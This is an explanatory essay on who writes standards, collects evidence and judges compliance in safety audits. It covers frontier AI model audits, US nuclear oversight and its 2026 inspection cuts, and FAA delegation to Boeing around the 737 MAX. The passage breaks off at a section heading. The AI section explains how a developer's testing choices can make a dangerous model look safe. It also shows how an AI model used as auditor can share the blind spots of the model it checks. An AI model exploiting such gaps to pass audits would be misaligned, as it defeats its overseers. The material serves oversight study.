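# Who writes the standards, collects the evidence and judges compliance in safety audits, from nuclear power to advanced AI

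## The three roles in an audit and who can fill them

A safety audit checks a company, a product or an AI model against a standard. Audits exist because the people who would be harmed by a failure usually cannot inspect the thing themselves. Airline passengers, for example, cannot examine the aircraft's wiring. Nuclear power, aviation, medicine, telecommunications and company accounting all have established audits. Advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is audited too, but there is far less agreement on who should do which part of the audit.

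*Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives a standard definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the audited object meets the criteria. "Independent" here means that the auditors are not responsible for what they audit. They may still work for the same company, so an engineer from another department can qualify. Whether that is independent enough depends a good deal on which part of the audit the engineer does.

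### Standard, evidence, judgement

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes, divides every audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it. Each step is a role that a different organisation can fill.

Whoever writes the standard decides what counts as acceptable and how to test for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the standard can be a company's own policies, regulation or industry good practice. They also warn that if a company claims only that it "thought about safety before deploying" a system, an auditor can verify the claim and the public will still learn almost nothing.

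The evidence collector gathers records, measurements, interviews and test results. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit evidence* counts this material as evidence only if it is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. The judge then compares the evidence with the standard, decides whether to require more tests or corrections, and writes the report.

Stein and colleagues separate the audit itself from the tasks that follow the report: deciding who may read the results, imposing consequences on a company that fails, and sometimes checking the auditor's work. This last task is effectively another audit, with the auditor as its subject. The separation matters in practice because effective oversight requires both a sound audit and someone with the power to act on it.

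People often confuse certification with accreditation. Certification is a formal statement that a product or company meets a standard. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, describes it as written assurance from an independent body. Accreditation is a formal statement that an auditor, laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work and, under the international definition in ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, that it is impartial and operates consistently. For example, an accredited laboratory may test a new radio and an accredited certifier may then certify it, but their accreditation doesn't guarantee that the radio is good.

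### A benchmark test, role by role

Much depends on who holds which role, as AI benchmarks illustrate. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that a tester asks an AI model. It is one kind of evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit may use the result as evidence.

Suppose a government fears that a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Someone has to choose the questions and the pass mark. They might choose 200 multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting and rule that the model passes if it answers fewer than 60% correctly, since right answers signal danger. Stein and colleagues note that the metric has to match the purpose of the audit, so choosing it may take a specialist in the risk as well as one in AI. Someone then formats the questions, connects the testing software and runs the model. It gets 114 right,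 or 57%.

Someone must now decide how to interpret the 57% score, which is below the 60% threshold. If the 200 questions are a random sample of the subject, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven percentage points, so the model's true level could easily be above 60%. A cautious judge would order more tests before allowing the model's release.

The result changes if the developer runs the test and the government keeps the other roles. The developer tests the version it plans to sell, which declines some dangerous requests. The model refuses 40 of the questions, including 24 it would have answered correctly, and the developer counts refusals as wrong answers. The score drops to 90 out of 200, or 45%, and the government sees a comfortable pass. Nobody has lied, but the score reflects the model's refusals as well as its knowledge, and a user who found a way around the refusals would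 get the knowledge. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues list access to model versions with minimal safeguards among the things auditors may need.

The harm would be different if the developer held only a different role. If the government wrote the questions and ran them properly, but the developer judged the result, the developer could note that 57% is below 60% and release the model without another test.

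If the developer both writes the standard and collects the evidence, it can also move the pass mark to 75%, or pick questions about diagrams that the model happens to read badly. An outside judge can then correctly confirm that 45% is less than 75%, but that judgement is nearly worthless.

If the developer holds all three roles, the public gets a sentence in a release document stating that the model stayed below the company's threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether the test was careful or whether the threshold changed after the score came in, even though the statement may well be true and the company may have been stricter with itself than any regulator would have been.

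The developer can still have a useful role in testing. Its staff are likely to know the model best, and a tester who doesn't know how to get good work out of the model can also produce a 45% result unintentionally. Stein and colleagues expect developers to help collect evidence under any arrangement, but it is harder to decide who else should take part.

### Four kinds of auditor

Stein and colleagues sort the candidates into four types. A public body is a regulator or other state institution. A publicly appointed auditor is an outsider whom a public body chooses, regardless of who pays. A company-selected auditor is an outsider whom the audited company chooses and usually pays. An internal auditor is an employee or unit of the audited company. The table lists their typical strengths and weaknesses.

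| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | High: the company neither chooses nor pays it | Slow to expand | Grows where the public cares about the risk; may lack niche skills | Legal powers, and suited to holding secret material |
| Publicly appointed auditor | Fairly high: must satisfy the public body to win more work | Tendering causes delay | Specialists from a wide pool | Weaker than the state's; may need security clearance |
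| Company-selected auditor | At risk: leniency may win repeat business | A market can expand quickly | Specialists from a wide pool | Weaker than the state's; may need security clearance |
| Internal auditor | Low: shares the company's interests | On hand, but depends on company size | Knows the product best, its outside effects less well | Usually the best |

These are tendencies that Stein and colleagues took from the auditing literature and call idealised. They did not measure how well any of the four performs, and each can fall short of its entry in the table.

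A public body can come under political pressure, and its inspectors have a reason to be lenient if they hope to work for the company later. The body's mandate also tends to weaken when the public loses interest in the risk, even if the risk is growing. A publicly appointed auditor doesn't have to please the company to get the audit, but may also be selling the company consulting. Stein and colleagues think such conflicts are common enough that they describe this type of auditor as only potentially independent. A company-selected auditor has a more obvious conflict, because a client who dislikes the report can hire someone else next year.

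Internal auditors can see almost everything, unless gatekeepers inside the company restrict them, but they work under the same pressure as their colleagues to cut costs and release the product. Brundage and colleagues also point to groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, even when no one acts in bad faith. Requiring internal auditors to report to the board instead of management can help. Larger companies could also spare more people for checking; in 2024, Stein and colleagues put Google at close to 200,000 employees and OpenAI at fewer than 3,000.

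Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence on a scale from 0 to 3. A team that reviews its own work scores 0, and another team in the same reporting line scores 1. A separate organisation that the audited company pays scores 2, which is where they place most third-party audits of algorithms today. An auditor scores 3 if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. The scale has no obvious place for an auditor that the state picks and the company pays. For such mixed cases, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) offers the modest remedy of having each audit state who selected the auditor, who funds it, and whether the auditor helped to develop or operate the system.

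Even an independently appointed and paid auditor could be a poor check if it uses AI to do the checking. It might have one AI model mark the answers of another, and two models from the same family may share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for this. If the audited model and the auditing model each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss it with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). If each model misses one fault in ten and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss one fault in a hundred. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5 in a hundred. At a correlation of 1, both miss ten in a hundred, so the auditing model catches nothing that the audited model missed. The formula does not show how correlated the misses of real models are.

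### What auditors examine and how deeply

Audits also differ in what they examine. A governance audit looks at how a company runs itself, including who approves releases, how the company identifies risks and what it would do in an emergency. Most of the evidence is documents. A security audit checks whether an intruder could steal or tamper with the company's technology and data, and covers locks and guards as well as computer networks. A product audit, called a model audit in AI, examines the product itself. Model audits can include benchmarks, adversarial tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave, and studies of the model's effects on users and society.

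Some audit tasks need far more labor than others. Stein and colleagues asked AI auditing experts what each task would need within one to three years if the risks proved serious, and got eleven replies. The estimates were one to three people for a week to run automated benchmarks, and 10 to 100 people for a month for adversarial testing by experts in weapons and other specialist dangers. Stein and colleagues treat these 2024 guesses as rough, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the guesses were well off. It also affects who can do the work, since governance and security auditors already exist in other industries, while people who can probe an advanced model are scarce.

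A good result on one object does not carry over to another. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes from aviation the condition that evidence must come from the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system. For example, a model that passes on its own may still fail once a hospital connects it to patient records. The paper cites a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

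The depth of access limits what an auditor can find in a model audit. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, much as a customer does; according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testing of AI works this way. Grey-box access covers part of the model's interior, such as its written intermediate reasoning, the raw scores from which it picks each next word, or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers set during training. In the virus example, black-box access is enough to count right answers. An auditor with grey-box access could read the reasoning behind the refusals and might find the right answers there, and an auditor with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing and run the test again. Governance and security audits instead need access to offices, staff and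 board minutes.

An auditor with deep access can still be given false evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish how much an auditor sees from whether anyone could have altered it first. Even if a developer handed over every log it has, the auditor would still be relying on the developer's word unless an outside record could expose changes made after the logs were written. Such a record would not catch a log that was false from the start.

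The division of roles in auditing advanced AI is disputed because developers have much of the expertise and nearly all of the access, while outsiders bear much of the risk, which nobody can yet estimate well. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in the most sensitive model tests. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would be skilled and fast enough, and partly because spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

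## State inspectors at nuclear power plants

In nuclear power, the state controls nearly all of the audit. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency led by five commissioners, writes the rules for commercial reactors, keeps its own inspectors at every plant and decides how serious each failing is. The company that runs the plant, called the operator, still supplies much of the evidence and drafts some of the detailed guidance. Since 2024, Congress and the president have pushed the NRC to inspect less.

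### Rules from the state, templates from the industry

The NRC's rules bind every operator, but some set a goal and let the operator choose how to meet it. Its cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires operators to protect the digital systems that matter for safety, security and emergency response. These protections must withstand the "design-basis threat", which the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* defines as the set of attackers' characteristics, equipment and tactics that a plant must be able to defend against. Each operator writes its own cybersecurity plan and submits it to the NRC for approval.

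The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, drafted a template for these plans, NEI 08-09. The NRC reviewed and accepted it, and also published its own guidance. An operator can fill in the template with its plant's details and expect approval, and inspectors then hold the operator to the approved plan. In practice, the industry's text becomes the standard. The industry could use this to write a lenient standard for itself, though operators know their equipment and the NRC can refuse a template. Stein and colleagues' case study of nuclear cybersecurity likewise found that all types of auditor help to develop the audit, but only public bodies and internal auditors collect the evidence, and only public bodies judge it.

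British operators write more of the case for their plants' safety than American operators do, although American operators also submit safety analyses to get a licence. A British operator must produce a safety case, meaning a documented argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough to run. The Office for Nuclear Regulation then judges whether the argument holds. By law, operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and show how they do so, so following a list of rules isn't enough. The regulator needs staff who can find the flaws in a long argument that someone else wrote, including anything its author left out.

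### What the operator reports and what inspectors see

Much of the evidence comes from the operator. Its staff record problems, and what the company did about them, in an internal corrective action programme, which NRC inspectors read. Every quarter, the operator also sends the NRC performance indicators such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. Only one indicator covers security, and it measures the availability of the plant's intrusion detectors.

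The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They check that safety equipment is set up correctly, watch the control room, inspect fire protection and maintenance, and respond when something breaks. They see the plant on ordinary days, which visiting inspectors rarely do. Visiting teams bring specialists and people who haven't grown used to how its staff work. Until 2026, the NRC's regional offices sent each plant one large engineering team every four years, for about 490 hours of inspection, and three smaller teams, for 210 hours each. These teams looked for design flaws and neglected maintenance that might otherwise stay hidden until an accident.

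Mock attacks test whether a plant's guards can stop an opposing force with the abilities of the design-basis threat from reaching vital equipment. In 2025 the NRC held 33 of these exercises, nearly all at power plants, and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective.

These inspections still cover only a sample. Every plant gets the baseline programme, however well it performs. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, puts this programme at 2,018 hours a year for a typical site with two reactors before the latest cuts. That is roughly one employee's working year, so inspectors must rely on the operator to find most of its own faults.

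### How a finding gets its colour

The NRC judges the evidence through its Reactor Oversight Process, which it introduced in 2000 because its earlier system seemed inconsistent and subjective. The process has seven "cornerstones", such as preventing the events that start accidents, keeping safety systems ready to respond, and protecting the plant from sabotage. The NRC rates each finding and performance indicator Green, White, Yellow or Red.

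Suppose a resident inspector learns that a backup cooling pump has failed because mechanics skipped its maintenance. The inspector first asks whether this is a performance deficiency, meaning that the operator broke a requirement or its own standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. The skipped maintenance meets this definition, so the inspector next asks whether the problem is "more than minor". The operator must fix even a minor problem, but the NRC normally doesn't document it as a finding. The pump failure is more than minor, so it falls under the cornerstone for safety systems, and NRC analysts estimate the risk.

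For a fault like this, the estimate is the increase in the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Under NRC guidance, an increase below one in a million is Green, one to ten in a million is White, ten to 100 in a million is Yellow, and anything higher is Red. Say the chance is 10 in a million per year with the pump working and 50 in a million without it. If the pump was out for a tenth of a year, the fault added 40 × 0.1 = 4 in a million, which makes it White. If the mechanics had noticed after three days, the fault would have added about 0.3 in a million, and the same mistake would be Green. The operator can contest the estimate before the NRC settles on a colour.

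A Green finding needs no further NRC action once the operator has corrected the fault. A White finding typically leads to a supplemental inspection, in which the NRC checks that the operator understands the cause and has dealt with it. The NRC combines findings and indicators in a table called the action matrix. If they show more problems or more serious ones, the NRC inspects the plant more and, in the extreme case, orders it to shut down. It handles wilful violations separately and can impose fines. The public can see the colours, but the NRC withholds the details of security findings worse than Green because they might help an attacker.

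### Peer review behind closed doors

The industry also inspects itself. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to assess its members' plants. The teams include experienced staff from other operators and compare each plant with the industry's best practice, whereas the NRC checks compliance with the rules. *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, calling these reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A poor rating embarrasses an operator's executives in front of their peers and can raise the operator's insurance costs.

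INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, arguing that people speak more freely to a reviewer who won't publish what they say. Critics answer that the public bears the risk of an accident but can't see what may be the most thorough review a plant gets. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, sued for INPO safety reports that the NRC held, and lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. The court allowed the NRC to withhold commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and wouldn't normally release.

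The argument for candour seems sound to me, but confidentiality also limits what peer review can replace. Outsiders cannot tell a strict review from a lenient one, and INPO depends on the companies it reviews. Commissioner Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, treats peer review as a complement to NRC inspection and says it should not replace inspection. Peer review also covers only companies that join. Camacho reports that one of nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for advanced reactors is in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

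### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The cooling water contained boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, and leaking acid had corroded the lid over several years. In one place only a thin stainless-steel lining kept the coolant in. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure alone, but it held and nobody was hurt.

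Boric acid deposits had built up on the lid, and photographs from a refuelling shutdown in 2000 showed them stained with rust. Rust particles also kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors inside the reactor building. NRC inspectors knew about some of these signs but didn't understand what they meant.

The NRC also relied on what the operator, FirstEnergy, told it about earlier inspections of the lid. In late 2001, after other plants had found cracks in the tubes that pass through their lids, NRC staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year and check its own tubes. FirstEnergy argued for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had done so largely to spare the company money, but the NRC's chairman at the time disputed this. In an agreement with prosecutors, FirstEnergy admitted that employees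 had knowingly misled the NRC.

The state wrote the rules, had inspectors on site and could shut the plant down, but it still came close to missing the hole because the decisive evidence came from the operator. Afterwards the NRC ordered regular lid inspections at similar plants and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. King's paper now recommends fewer hours for the boric acid review, citing inspectors' survey answers and good industry performance. That may be reasonable after two decades of closer attention to lids, but a review that rarely finds a problem can still be worth doing.

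### The cuts of 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to find ways to improve its oversight. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the agency to revise the oversight process and its security rules to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The staff cut some inspection samples to the permitted minimum that July, and in February 2026 King sent the commissioners a plan for the rest. The table compares the yearly hours per site in the old programme with those in the plan.

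| Inspection area | Old programme | Staff plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem resolution and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The total falls by 38%. The Commission approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with two notable changes (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The staff had wanted to abolish the team inspection that checks whether an operator finds and fixes its own problems, but the Commission kept it once every three years, with a smaller team and a narrower scope. It also changed the new 175-hour engineering inspection from yearly to once every three years.

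NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) still gives the reduction as 38%, which is the figure for the staff's plan. On King's figures, the engineering change alone removes another 117 hours a year, which would bring the cut to about 44%. Keeping the team inspection adds some hours back, so the final cut is below 44%.

The case for cutting is that plants have performed better over 25 years. According to King, the yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment faults that bring a plant closer to core damage) has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years. Findings worse than Green have averaged about 70% fewer per year since 2015 than in the years before. Some inspections took many hours and found little. Nieh said in an NRC press release that the changes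 "right-size" oversight and let the agency concentrate on what matters most.

The figures for shutdowns are the most convincing of these, since a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is watching. Findings are weaker evidence because they depend on how hard inspectors look and what they choose to write up. The NRC's security inspections, for example, produced 48% fewer findings in 2025 than in 2024, and the agency attributes part of the drop to its own change of approach. A larger problem is that performance improved while the NRC was inspecting heavily, with hours peaking near 2,400 a year from 2007 to 2012 by Crowell's account. The record therefore can't show that performance will hold with about half as many hours, and King concedes that no exact relation between hours and performance is available.

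Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, objects to judging engineering inspections by the seriousness of their findings. He says their purpose is to discover how close equipment is to failing, so a run of Green findings may mean that inspectors are catching faults early. He and Crowell approved most of the plan but wanted the engineering inspection to stay annual, and the Commission overrode them. King's own list of drawbacks includes the chance that inspectors will miss hidden faults without large team inspections. An NRC staff member told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

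The Commission also raised the threshold for a finding. Under the new criteria, a safety system must normally have actually lost its function, so if an inspector discovers a worn bearing in the cooling pump while the pump can still do its job, the fault is minor. The operator must correct it, but the public will probably see no finding. The staff argue that the old test was subjective and that inspectors applied it unevenly, and Crowell and Marzano both accept this. But more faults will now appear only in the operator's records, and Marzano describes the combined effect of the changes as "greater reliance on licensees". He therefore asked the staff to review the NRC's agreement with INPO, and the Commission told them to do so after an assessment due in December 2028.

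### Mock attacks, staff and independence

Security inspections are changing more fundamentally. On 2 April, the Commission decided to stop running mock attacks after the current three-year cycle and instead observe one exercise that the operator conducts (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Operators will have a larger part in writing the scenarios even before then. The NRC had already reduced its own exercises from three to two and in 2014 began inspecting operator-run ones as well. It argues that plant security has matured and that exercises should be about learning and correcting weaknesses.

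Edwin Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), compares the new arrangement to professional wrestling, because the plant's managers will test their own guards. I think he is right about the conflict of interest, although much depends on details the NRC has not settled, such as whether its observers can reject an easy scenario or demand a second attempt. Those powers would leave the state some control over the evidence, but if observers can only watch, it will do little more than judge the result. The NRC's staff must send the commissioners a transition plan by June 2028.

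The Commission also moved cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three. The NRC relies partly on contractors for these inspections and has asked its staff whether they could take over the work by 2029. Brody's *NRC Inspector General Audits Agency's Cybersecurity; Identifies Staffing Issues* summarises an earlier inspector-general audit, which found that the programme generally gave assurance but had trouble staffing its inspections and lacked performance measures.

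In June 2025 the NRC expected about 10.8% of its employees to leave during the fiscal year, more than in previous years, while a hiring freeze allowed only limited exceptions. Seven resident inspector offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, according to the NRC, though this was better than in earlier years. The remaining resident inspectors will take on work from the regional specialists, whom the Commission wants trained to help license new reactors. Crowell doubts that staff can switch between these jobs so easily. He also recalls a lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had become too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the ones already running. GAO (2026), the congressional audit office, reported in June that the NRC had implemented none of the nine recommendations GAO identified as priorities in May 2025. GAO's current priorities for the NRC include having enough knowledgeable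 staff for licence reviews.

The NRC's independence from the White House is a separate matter from its independence from the operators. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists several protections from White House influence, including a limit of three commissioners from one party, a bar on dismissing commissioners without cause, and the NRC's legal separation from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said that the president had given no cause. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that Energy Department officials now sit on a steering board for the NRC's reform. The White House replied that overregulation had stifled nuclear energy for decades and that the NRC's new leaders recognise its potential. Elected governments are entitled to decide how much regulation they want, but an inspector whose agency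 is under orders to reduce burdens may hesitate to press a costly finding, even if nobody interferes with the finding itself. FedScoop reports that the White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut funding for the NRC's inspector general, whose office criticised the agency after Davis-Besse.

The NRC will have trouble telling whether the new programme works. Serious accidents are too rare to serve as a measure, and the number of documented findings will probably fall whatever happens at the plants, because the threshold for documenting them has risen. Crowell asked the staff to say by the end of 2026 which indicators they would use and what results would count as a sign of harm. The Commission ordered a broad review of the changes but didn't include that request in its decision.

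## Aircraft certification delegated to the manufacturer's staff

Unlike NRC inspectors at nuclear plants, who are federal employees, many of the people who check new American aircraft on the government's behalf work for the company that builds them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and approves the design, but it lets engineers at manufacturers such as Boeing decide whether much of that design complies. Stein and colleagues, who rate aviation as highly critical, describe public bodies as heavily involved in all three audit steps in that industry. Their description fits the FAA's formal authority better than it fits who does the daily work.

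An airliner needs three approvals before it can carry passengers.

| Approval | What it confirms | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design meets the airworthiness rules | The FAA |
| Production certificate | The factory can repeatedly build aircraft to the approved design | The FAA |
| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate | The FAA or, with its permission, a unit of the manufacturer's staff |

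### Rules from the FAA, methods from committees

Many of the FAA's rules for large aircraft set a goal without prescribing how to meet it. The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure, which makes the crew's work noticeably harder, about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

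Industry committees then work out how to meet these goals. For software, the usual method is DO-178C, a standard from RTCA, a non-profit whose committees include manufacturers, suppliers and regulators. RTCA wrote it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and the FAA accepts it as one way to comply. DO-178C assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A, for catastrophic effects, has 71 objectives, some of which need a check by someone other than the author. Level D has 26, and level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has none. For small aircraft, the FAA went further in 2017 and replaced many detailed rules with broad goals, which manufacturers can meet using methods written by committees of ASTM International, another standards body.

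As with the nuclear industry's templates, companies help write the text they must follow, and the regulator can refuse it. DO-178C tests whether software meets its requirements, but the requirements themselves may be wrong, and no amount of strictness would remove that limit.

The manufacturer produces nearly all of the evidence, although FAA pilots fly some of the tests. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights and ran about 1,000 hours of ground tests for the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of its 737, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Much of the evidence is on paper, including the system safety assessments, in which engineers work out what could fail, how often, and what the pilots would do about it. A wrong assumption in an assessment can go undetected through thousands of hours of uneventful flying. Boeing's *737-10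 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports that only 32% of the MAX 10's assessments were complete when the company announced the end of flight testing in July 2026.

### How an employee comes to act for the FAA

The FAA has delegated some of its checking for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created the present arrangement, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a company and the company chooses the people who do the checking.

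*Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, sets out the procedure. A company applies with a list of the functions it wants to perform and a draft procedures manual. The FAA checks that the company has suitable staff, facilities and experience, and that there is a need to delegate. According to an FAA guide, the authorisation is "a privilege, not a right", and the need to delegate depends partly on the agency's own workload and resources. Once the FAA approves the manual, the company can appoint members to its ODA unit, and they may perform only the functions the manual lists.

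The company pays these members, but they answer to the FAA when they do delegated work, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains. The regulations require the company to protect them from interference and conflicting duties.

For each new aircraft, the manufacturer draws up plans showing how it will comply with each rule, and the FAA decides which findings to keep and which to delegate. If it delegates the finding on a cabin light, for example, the company's ordinary engineers test the light and write up the data, and a unit member decides whether it complies. The FAA then reviews the unit's work on the whole design and issues the type certificate if it agrees. If an approval depends on a finding the FAA has kept, unit members cannot issue it until the FAA has made that finding.

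On paper, the FAA has very broad powers to supervise the unit. It may inspect the company's facilities, products and records at any time and may suspend or end the authorisation for any reason. The company must also audit its own unit periodically and report any unsafe condition it finds in products the unit has approved. Using these powers well requires inspectors who know where to look. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA inspectors often caught paperwork errors instead of problems that could disable critical systems. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, includes this finding among several earlier warnings about the programme.

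### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA has far too few staff to do all the certification work itself. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data. Around 2019, the FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 members, or roughly 62 for each of the 24 engineers. Replacing them one for one with FAA staff, at an assumed $200,000 a person, would cost $300 million a year. That estimate is probably too high, because unit members can have other duties, but even a third of it would be a large bill for supervising one company.

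Manufacturers also have most of the expertise. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026), a post on a travel blog that favours delegation, gives figures of roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA prefers companies to individual designees mainly for administrative reasons. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from an aviation trade association, quotes the agency's view that "managing organizations is more efficient".

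Defenders of delegation can cite the safety record of US airlines, which flew more than 10 million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger death in total. That record is hard to reconcile with the claim that delegation is reckless. But pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to it, and it excludes crashes of American-built aircraft flown by foreign airlines.

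The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. But in a survey that ended in February 2020, 54% of respondents in its certification service thought it did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organisation replied, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented, though by then the 737 MAX had given them good reason for concern.

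### The flight-control software of the 737 MAX

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some extreme manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

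Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which made a single sensor easier to justify. If a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours, one sensor would just meet the limit for a major failure. It would miss the limit for a catastrophic failure by a factor of 10,000, and the ban on single faults would rule it out anyway. If MCAS acted only when two independent sensors agreed, the chance that both failed in the same hour would be 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, which is within the catastrophic limit.

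The classification was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Several members of the ODA unit knew about this test but, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

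The committee found other cases in which unit members did not inform the FAA. In 2013 a unit member approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later told the committee that its staff had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the same record shows that this applied to internal use. In 2016 a unit member asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing's engineers concluded that repeated activation broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and the question never reached the FAA. Another member knew in 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. The alert was part of the approved design, but he did not tell the FAA about the fault.

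When Boeing surveyed unit members in 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Members also had less direct contact with the FAA than the earlier individual designees, because company managers and advisers now handled much of the communication. This spared FAA specialists many routine questions, but colleagues with a schedule to keep could explain a concern away before anyone at the agency heard it.

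The FAA meanwhile delegated most of its certification tasks to Boeing, going from 28 of 87 at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign experts that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that the agency had initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated that too. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far. The inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of this change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived those training officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

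On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The day before, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit of the same aircraft had recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, another false reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people.

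The House committee argues that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. That is plausible, particularly for the simulator test, but the agency's conduct between the crashes suggests that better information might not have been enough. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure, and the agency itself, rather than any unit member, decided to let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

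Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If they are right, the standard failed as well. MCAS acted on the sensor reading it received, as its designers had specified. The dangerous mistakes were in the design and in what Boeing expected of the pilots, and the findings of the crash investigations did not depend on a coding error of the kind DO-178C is meant to catch.

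### What the 2020 law changed

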